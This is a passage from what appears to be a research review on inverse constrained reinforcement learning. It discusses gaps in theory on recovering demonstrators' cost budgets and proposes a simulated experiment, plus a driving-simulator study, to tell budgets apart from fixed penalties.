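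The theory has the same gap. Yue and colleagues prove how many samples their algorithms need to recover the set of possible costs. One of their two bounds grows with the square of a sum that includes the budget, so a tighter budget makes the cost easier to learn. Each sample is a step in the environment at which the observer also sees what the demonstrator would do. Since the paper assumes a deterministic demonstrator when the budget is positive, seeing one action per state is enough to know the policy. An observer would have to watch many trips to learn the policy of a driver who takes the shortcut on 20% of them, and the bounds don't cover this case.

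This finding may be incomplete because the table above omits some of the 18 methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues. The survey classifies methods by framework, type of state space, randomness, coverage of the data and number of agents, but not by how they treat the budget. One omitted method, an offline method by Quan and others (2024), mainly addresses budgets of zero. Another, by Qiao and others (2023), sorts mixed demonstrations into groups and infers a separate constraint for each, which could be a starting point for motorists with different budgets. A method by Liu and Zhu learns the reward and the cost together. Tests of budget recovery may exist in such work or in studies published since the survey.

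### An experiment that would test it

A small simulated task would be enough, as long as violations pay and the researchers know every quantity:

1. Give every action a cost of 0 or 1, make sure that each state offers a free action, and use a discount factor of 1. This fixes the unit and the zero point of the cost.
2. Train demonstrators with budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. Check that an unconstrained agent earns more, so that the budgets bind, and measure each demonstrator's average cost over 100,000 episodes. At a rate of 5%, that leaves a standard error of 0.07 points.
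3. Give each method 50, 200 and 2,000 demonstrations, and repeat this with fresh draws. Divide the learned cost and budget by the cost of one chosen violation, and report how far the budget is from the true one. For methods that return an interval, also report how often it contains the true value.
4. Raise the reward for violations, let the demonstrators adapt under their old budgets, and compare the learned agents with them.
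5. Repeat everything with demonstrators who have a fixed penalty instead of a budget, chosen so that they violate equally often under the old reward.

The fourth and fifth steps matter because a method can match the demonstrators' average cost without learning that it is a limit. In the two-route example, when pay rises to 12, the shortcut's share of trips is 20% under the budget and 65% under the penalty. Thirteen trips at the new pay are enough to tell the two apart. If the observer infers a budget when five or fewer of those trips use the shortcut, and a penalty otherwise, the probability of error is below 5% whichever is true.

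Researchers could run the same test with people in a driving simulator. They could tell the participants to use the closed road on at most one trip in five, pay them for short travel times and then change the pay. The results would also show how far people deviate from a budget they know.
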